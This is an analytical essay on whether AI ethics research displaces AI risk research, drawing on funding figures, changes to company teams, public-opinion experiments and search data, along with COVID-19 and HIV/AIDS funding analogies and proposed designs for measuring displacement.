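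The largest recent pledge on the ethics side came from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* announced a five-year programme on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The first grants from the coalition's shared fund came in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. Another $3 million went to a project on how communities can influence AI.

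| Funder | Main field | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI risk | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | AI risk | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI risk | About $30–40 million a year recently |
| The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute | AI risk | Over £27 million in its first round |
| Humanity AI | AI ethics and wider social effects | $500 million over five years |

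The figures for Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose amounts are often best guesses. The digest profiles none of the ten Humanity AI foundations, and Humanity AI's priorities also suggest little overlap. Even the examples under its "security" heading are driverless cars and automated lending decisions, and Humanity AI (2026) limited its $10 million open call in September to education, work and culture.

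Even if the ten foundations would otherwise have spent all of Humanity AI's money on risk research, which is very unlikely, the loss would average $100 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The comparison is rough because some of Coefficient Giving's commitments cover several years, and Humanity AI is only part of the money for ethics. But a foundation that has spent decades on inequality probably would not have funded work on deceptive AI, so most of its ethics grants do not displace risk grants.

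### Where the money might overlap

Public funders are more likely to pay for both fields. The Alignment Project's first round funded more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, among the backers. UKRI also funds Responsible AI UK, a £31 million programme that began in 2023 and is closer to ethics. Both programmes depend on the same government's research budget, so they could compete. However, UKRI's commitment to Responsible AI UK didn't stop it from later joining the Alignment Project.

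The US National Science Foundation has also supported both fields. It started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon in 2019 and one on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy in 2023. Each partner was interested in the subject and contributed money, so the funding available through the agency is less fixed than its own budget suggests.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a private funder with some interest in both fields. It pays for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), it also announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits to explore how AI could help with community services, the arts and local journalism. Most of this money supports using AI rather than ethics research, but the same board could have spent it on model safety.

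Competition for money could grow as people who became rich from AI decide what to fund. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. These donors haven't settled on all their causes, so a persuasive case for spending on ethics could lead them to give less to risk research than they otherwise would, even while risk research receives more than before.

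Growing interest in AI ethics, and in AI generally, doesn't seem to have brought many new donors to risk research yet. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time.

Money may not be the main limit on risk research at present. Coefficient Giving reports that it is limited mainly by its own staff's time, and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, losing ten capable students to fairness would hurt risk research more than losing ten grants. But the difference in funding makes it hard for ethics organisations to attract such students with pay. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for a single safety laboratory, Redwood Research, and encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. A grant of $500,000 might pay two or three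 people for a year. Students who choose ethics despite this probably have reasons for preferring it, and many would not have chosen risk research anyway.

### Ethics and safety teams at AI companies

AI companies can employ both kinds of researcher, and several have closed teams in one field or the other. Twitter cut most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven by late 2022. The company laid off the remaining members in March 2023 but kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products.

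OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on preparing for very capable AI.

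If ethics teams had been keeping risk teams small, closing the ethics teams should have led the same companies to do more on risk. Meta and Microsoft both published their frameworks for severe risks after these cuts, but their promise to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 explains the timing better than the cuts do. Meta's reassignments and Leike's complaint both suggest that the companies gave products priority over the teams they closed.

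Researchers can also stay in their field after their team closes. Leike went to Anthropic to continue working on alignment. Gebru, who had led Google's ethics team until a dispute over a paper in 2020, founded DAIR the following year with $1 million each from Ford and MacArthur. Each found support from organisations that mostly fund that researcher's field, though two well-known researchers aren't a representative sample. Companies rarely publish how many people work on each subject, so smaller transfers between teams would be hard to detect.

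### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

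Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
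| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in Study 1 they increased that worry. In Study 3, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about extinction.

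The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points around Study 3's result, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans.

Ratings are a weak test of distraction, because a participant can give every harm a 10, but a newspaper editor can't put every harm on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank harms against one another, which forces a choice, but they based their test of the distraction argument on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes drew the fairly modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of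 present ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's article gives regression results only for the existential-risk headlines. They have published their data, though, so other researchers could use responses from the group that read about immediate risks to estimate whether news about bias makes people less worried about extinction.

### A survey that tested both directions

A 2023 survey of 82 students tested for crowding out in both directions by asking some students about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. If thinking about one subject crowds out the other, students should have cared less about whichever came second.

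Students who began with bias considered safety no less important and were no less supportive of safety policy or funding for safety research. Students who began with safety were no less concerned about bias, and they supported policy on bias somewhat more (a standardised effect of 0.23). Students who were more concerned about one subject also tended to be more concerned about the other (a correlation of 0.28).

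This survey is one of the few direct tests of whether attention to ethics lowers concern about AI risk, but it is small. With about 41 students in each group, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is far larger than question order usually produces. The one significant result could be due to chance, because the survey tested three measures in two directions. That gives roughly a one in four chance of at least one significant result even if order had no effect. The correlation may only mean that some people worry more than others about everything to do with AI.

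### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Another study from late 2023 looked for distraction outside experiments, after the spring's warnings about extinction. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the risk side, used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 ethics topics, advocates and organisations. The causal model amounts to two equations:

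Y = βX + γA + U

X = αA + V

Here Y is interest in an ethics topic, X is interest in existential risk from AI, and A is interest in AI generally. U and V stand for everything else that affects Y and X. The effect of X on Y is β, and a negative β would mean that interest in existential risk distracts from the ethics topic.

| Search topic | Estimated effect (β) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
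| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Ten of the 14 effects, measured in standard deviations, could not be distinguished from zero, including the one for algorithmic bias. Two were positive and two were negative. The study treats copyright as the only possible case of distraction, though most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero, so there is a little evidence of distraction on the subject that matters most here.

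None of these estimates is very reliable, because the model assumes that U and V are independent. An event such as a Senate hearing on both bias and extinction would violate that assumption by raising both kinds of interest at once. The model also holds general interest in AI constant. If warnings about extinction got people interested in AI as a whole and some of them then read about bias, β would not include that gain, even though this is exactly how the pool grows in Häggström's model.

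A check on people known for their work on AI risk gives another reason for doubt. By the model's estimate, interest in existential risk raised searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky by 0.1 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender, who dismisses such risks, by 0.4. Journalists asked critics like Bender to respond to the warnings, but it would be strange if the warnings had raised searches for her four times as much as for him.

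The model's most serious problem for anyone worried about risk research is its assumption that interest in ethics (Y) never changes interest in AI risk (X). If interest in ethics did reduce interest in risk, the negative relationship would show up in β and be mistaken for risk distracting from ethics.

The study's other data showed little sign of distraction. Ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the warnings as before them, though a person can follow any number of accounts. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so one made that August was too early to show much effect of the warnings. President Biden's executive order that October covered both fields' concerns.

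### From public concern to research and policy

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether attention to AI risk reduces concern about ethics, rather than the reverse. It also comes mostly from the public, over periods of a few minutes to a few months. If ethics crowds out risk research, it does so through decisions that researchers and officials make over several years. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes part of this point when it argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

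The experiments make it less plausible that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide between subjects. Officials probably don't have a fixed amount of worry either, but they do have fixed working hours. Public opinion could also affect their choices. Hoes and Gilardi found that people think immediate harms are more likely than existential ones, so a politician who follows public opinion might put a bill on deepfakes ahead of one on loss of control, even if voters were as worried about loss of control as ever.

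Officials had a fixed amount of time to divide at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects close to AI risk, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The government explained that existing international and national processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. A government that divides subjects between forums this way can expand its work on bias without taking time from work on loss of control, unless the same few officials have to prepare for both.

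## How displacement could be tested

Measuring how much AI ethics research displaces AI risk research requires an estimate of how much risk research people would have done if ethics research had grown less. The two fields' separate funders and circles of co-authors make displacement less likely, but they don't show how much there is.

### What ChatGPT did to both fields

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave ethics researchers a new system to check for bias and gave risk researchers a new one to attack. The release probably made people more worried about extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues argue. Researchers may also have used generative AI to write faster. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) found that social and behavioural scientists who used such tools published far more after ChatGPT came out. If AI researchers did the same, both fields would have grown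 without anyone becoming more interested in either.

A common cause like this can hide displacement. Suppose chatbots added 100 ethics papers and would have added 80 risk papers, but each extra ethics paper displaced 0.2 risk papers. Risk research would then grow by 60 papers instead of 80. Someone who saw only the two totals would calculate a displacement rate of −60/100, or −0.6, and conclude that ethics was helping. In general, if the common cause adds a papers to ethics and would add b to risk research, the apparent rate is

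d − b/a.

A steady number of risk papers is just as ambiguous. Chatbots could have prompted 20 risk papers while ethics research displaced 20, or neither could have had any effect. Unrelated causes can also look like displacement. If competition led AI companies to stop publishing safety research while universities were hiring ethicists, ethics papers would increase and risk papers would decrease, even though neither field had affected the other.

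Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT doesn't solve this, because everyone got access at about the same time. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares two groups of articles, but it doesn't attribute the difference that emerged after 2022 to chatbot use, because researchers in both groups had access to ChatGPT and the data don't show who used it. Publication delay also blurs the timing, since a researcher who published in 2023 may have finished the work before ChatGPT existed.

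### COVID-19 and the rest of medicine

Displacement is easier to study when something sudden affects some subjects much more than others. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, followed 28,318 medical subject headings month by month through 2019 and 2020, using about 3.6 million papers. They scored each heading by the proportion of its 2020 papers that also fell under a COVID-19 heading. Loss of taste scored 96%, and since nobody could have predicted this a year earlier, scientists can't have been moving into the subject in anticipation.

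Before January 2020, output under the related and unrelated headings followed similar trends. Afterwards, the number of papers under the most closely related headings rose about 6.5-fold relative to the rest, while the number under unrelated headings fell by 10 to 12%. Publications on clinical trials under those unrelated headings fell by 24%. Riccaboni and Verginer also found that much of the COVID-related work listed grants from before the pandemic, so some of the money was probably meant for other projects.

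Riccaboni and Verginer used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. It gives a good estimate of how much the pandemic boosted research on related subjects compared with unrelated ones. But if COVID-19 displaced other research, the unrelated subjects were affected too. The researchers therefore had to infer displacement from the fall in research on unrelated subjects, with no third group for comparison.

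Lockdowns could have caused the same fall. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on research activities* cites findings that academics lost 24% of their research productivity on average, and laboratory scientists up to 40%. Journals also hurried COVID-19 papers into print, which may have delayed others. A comparison with a science that also had to close its labs but had little to contribute on COVID-19 would help separate the effects of displacement from those of lockdowns.

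The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers towards some subjects and not others on a known date, but AI research has had no comparable event. ChatGPT drew researchers towards both ethics and risk. Most AI publication counts are also yearly, so a study that starts in 2020 has only three data points before ChatGPT, whereas Riccaboni and Verginer had twelve monthly data points before the pandemic.

### AIDS money and other health aid

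People working in global health also argued about crowding out in the 2000s. *'Show me the money'* notes that Rwanda, where 3% of people had HIV, received $47 million for HIV/AIDS but only $18 million for malaria, its leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report described this as a gross misallocation.

Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008) summarises figures from Jeremy Shiffman's 2008 study of whether AIDS funding was displacing other health aid. AIDS funding rose from about 5% of donors' health commitments in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05, but total commitments rose from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion. Health aid for everything else therefore roughly tripled, from about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Of the three other categories Shiffman tracked, only family planning shrank in real terms.

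The Center for Global Development points out that these figures don't show what would have happened without the AIDS money. Donors might have spent it on clinics, or they might have given less to health altogether if the epidemic had not caught their attention. Counts of AI ethics and safety papers have the same limitation.

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, got further by comparing countries. Their data showed how much each country received for each health problem every year from 1991 to 2007. In simplified form, their model for one problem, such as malaria, is

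log Wⱼₜ = α log Hⱼₜ + β log(Hₜ − Hⱼₜ) + uⱼ + vₜ + other terms.

Here Wⱼₜ is the malaria funding that country j received in year t, Hⱼₜ is its HIV funding, and Hₜ − Hⱼₜ is the HIV funding that went to all other countries. uⱼ accounts for lasting differences between countries, and vₜ accounts for changes that affected every country that year, such as a worldwide rise in health aid. The other terms include the previous year's funding and the country's income.

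This design uses the yearly term vₜ to deal with a common cause, but the term cannot be used with worldwide totals. With only one ethics figure and one risk figure for each year, vₜ can account for every change in risk research, leaving nothing from which to estimate displacement. The AI counts would have to be broken down by university, company or country.

Lordan and colleagues found that a 1% increase in a country's HIV funding reduced its general health-sector funding by 0.09%. Multiplying 0.09 by the ratio of health-sector funding to HIV funding gives the displacement rate. If a country receives equal amounts for both, the health sector loses nine cents for each extra dollar of HIV funding. If it receives three times as much for HIV as for the health sector, the loss is three cents.

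Malaria funding also fell, a year after HIV funding rose. Tuberculosis funding did not fall, probably because people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis, so donors see the two as problems to treat together. Interpretability might similarly protect some risk research from displacement by ethics, since researchers in both fields want it.

Donors didn't allocate HIV money to countries at random, so the estimates could still be wrong. For example, a donor who lost faith in a country's health ministry might cut support for its clinics and fund an AIDS charity instead. The clinics would have lost the money even if the charity had not existed. Lordan and colleagues checked one alternative explanation by adding each country's burden of malaria, tuberculosis and HIV to the model, and the malaria result held.

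### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Ethics grants can draw established risk researchers away only if those researchers are willing to change topic for money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to measure how willing scientists are to do this. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and scientists decide whether to apply.

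Most scientists apply for funding only if the topic is close to what they already do. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to past work influences the decision far more than the amount of money on offer. Myers estimates that scientists value a project one standard deviation closer to their earlier work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), a post about the study before its publication, Myers estimated that a 30% change of topic would cost roughly $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants.

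Myers also wanted to know whether winning a grant changed what scientists did. Winners usually have better proposals than losers, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. However, the same NIH panel often judges proposals that then compete for different institutes' money. Two equally good proposals can have different chances if one institute has a tighter budget. By comparing such proposals, Myers found that winners published more than losers and moved closer to the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four or five years.

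If AI researchers are as reluctant to change topics as the biomedical scientists Myers studied, a new ethics grant will move few people who already study misalignment. But AI researchers may be more flexible, because an interpretability researcher can often use the same models and computers to study bias, while a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000. Students have no established topic to give up, so Myers's estimates are little help in judging whether ethics attracts people who would otherwise have started in risk research.

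A grant can also increase work outside its intended subject. Lecture slides from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, describe a study that used "windfall" NIH funding as a natural experiment. Every $10 million led to 2.3 more industry patents, half of them for diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to fund. Companies that patented more in one area did not patent less in others. The researchers measured patents rather than papers, but they tested for displacement and found the opposite.

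### A worked example with universities

Suppose a foundation gives new ethics money to ten universities and none to ten similar ones. Researchers could count papers from the three years before the money arrived and from a later three-year period.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers, funded universities | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| Ethics papers, other universities | 90 | 120 | +30 |
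| Risk papers, funded universities | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Risk papers, other universities | 50 | 90 | +40 |

Both fields grew everywhere. But ethics would probably have grown by about 30 papers at the funded universities anyway, since it did so at the others, and risk research would have grown by about 40. The effects of the money are therefore

ΔE = 80 − 30 = 50

ΔR = 30 − 40 = −10

and the displacement rate is

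d = −ΔR/ΔE = 10/50 = 0.2.

Every five extra ethics papers displaced one risk paper. If we had looked only at the funded universities, we would have seen 80 more ethics papers and 30 more risk papers, and might have concluded that ethics research helped risk research.

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same number of papers without the grant. If we assume instead that they would have grown by the same percentage, the funded universities would have reached 108 risk papers and about 133 ethics papers without it. The grant then reduced the number of risk papers by 18 and added about 47 ethics papers, which nearly doubles d to 0.39. Data from earlier years can help show which assumption is better. Researchers can also repeat the calculation as if the grant had arrived two years earlier. If they find an "effect" before there was any grant, the groups were already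 changing differently.

Researchers moving between universities can also make the estimate misleading. Suppose the new ethics centres made some risk researchers feel unwelcome, and those who wrote five of the risk papers moved from funded universities to the others. Without the moves, the funded universities would have had 95 risk papers and the others 85, a rise of 35 in each group. The field would have lost no risk papers, yet the displacement rate calculated from the table would still be 0.2. Lordan and colleagues checked for effects across borders by including HIV money for other countries in their model, and they found none.

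The numbers in the table are also too small. If papers appear independently and at random, the standard error of ΔR is the square root of the four risk counts added together:

√(60 + 90 + 50 + 90) ≈ 17.

The 95% interval for ΔR runs from a loss of 43 papers to a gain of 23, so d could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. To reach just statistical significance, the study would need about eleven times as many papers, or nearly 2,000 risk papers in the later period alone. That is more than Silva and Oduro found at ten major conferences in all of 2025. Real papers also come in clusters, because one laboratory often writes several, which increases the uncertainty further.

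### Tests that could work for AI

A search of preprints found no study that applies a design like these to AI ethics and AI risk research. Roytburg and Miller discuss the distraction argument but say they do not try to settle it. The 2023 study of Google searches estimated the causal effect of interest in AI risk on interest in AI ethics, but not the reverse.

Researchers could take everyone who had published on AI risk by a certain date and see who later wrote about ethics. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) shows that such tracking is feasible. Jurgens linked author records from several databases and followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Between 2015–20 and 2021–26, the share of their papers at general machine-learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points, mostly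 because they changed conferences rather than topics. Someone who only counted papers at those conferences would have mistaken this shift for new interest in language.

This method's rule for selecting researchers would have to change. Jurgens kept only researchers who published at least one more language paper after 2020, which removed 1,222 of the original 5,403. A similar rule for AI risk would remove anyone who had left completely for ethics, and those are the most important people to find. Tracking researchers also can't show why someone moved or what a new student would otherwise have studied, though comparing students who had the same supervisor would help a little with the second problem.

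**Sudden changes in funding.** *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and then had trouble getting funded as US-China relations worsened. These scientists were more likely to change topics, and those who did lost less of their US funding. A sudden loss of ethics grants would allow a similar test. If ethics researchers who lost grants moved into risk research while similar researchers with secure grants did not, the two fields would be drawing on some of the same people.

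New funding for ethics research would allow a more direct test of crowding out, but the obvious cases are badly timed. The National Science Foundation's fairness programme with Amazon began in 2019, well before ChatGPT, but there was so little risk research then that even severe displacement would be hard to detect. Responsible AI UK began in 2023, when there was more risk research to displace, but ChatGPT and the warnings about extinction were changing both fields, so the effect of the funding would be hard to isolate. In either case, the funder may also have chosen universities where ethics research was already growing.

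**Near-miss applicants.** A funder could compare people who narrowly won an ethics grant with people who narrowly missed one. Chance largely decides who falls on each side of the line, so the two groups should be very similar, which makes this the most convincing of the tests. If those who missed out went on to write more risk papers than the winners, the grants probably displaced some. The release of ChatGPT would not distort the comparison, because both groups had access to it.

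Comparing applicants who narrowly won ethics grants with those who narrowly missed them requires the names and scores of rejected applicants, which funders rarely release. Myers needed the NIH's help to assemble his data. Few applicants will be close to the funding cutoff in any one competition, so several funders would probably have to pool their records. Some rejected applicants will also find ethics money elsewhere, which makes the grant's effect look smaller. There is also little time in which to detect an effect, since papers take two or three years to appear and, if AI is like medicine, the effect of a grant fades after four or five.

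**Fixed capacity.** If a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, each additional ethics paper takes a place from something else. But the big AI conferences have expanded. In Silva and Oduro's data, NeurIPS grew from 1,898 papers in 2020 to 5,286 in 2025, and ICLR from 687 to 3,703. ACL, a language conference, stayed roughly level, with 778 papers in 2020, 708 in 2021 and 700 in 2022, though safety papers were still rare then.

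Even at a full conference, an additional ethics paper would usually displace a paper on a subject other than safety. At the seven general conferences in 2025, about 6.7% of the papers that were not about ethics were about safety. If an ethics paper replaced one of these non-ethics papers at random, it would displace 0.067 safety papers on average. To show that the two fields compete especially closely, a study would have to find a rate clearly above that. A safety paper that loses its place can also appear at another conference, in which case the field has lost nothing.

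Government agencies with a fixed staff are a better place to test for displacement. Researchers could check whether an agency's work on severe risk fell when a new law or a scandal forced it to spend more time on discrimination, and compare that agency with one that faced no such demand. They would need staff time records, which agencies seldom publish, and only a handful of agencies work on both subjects.
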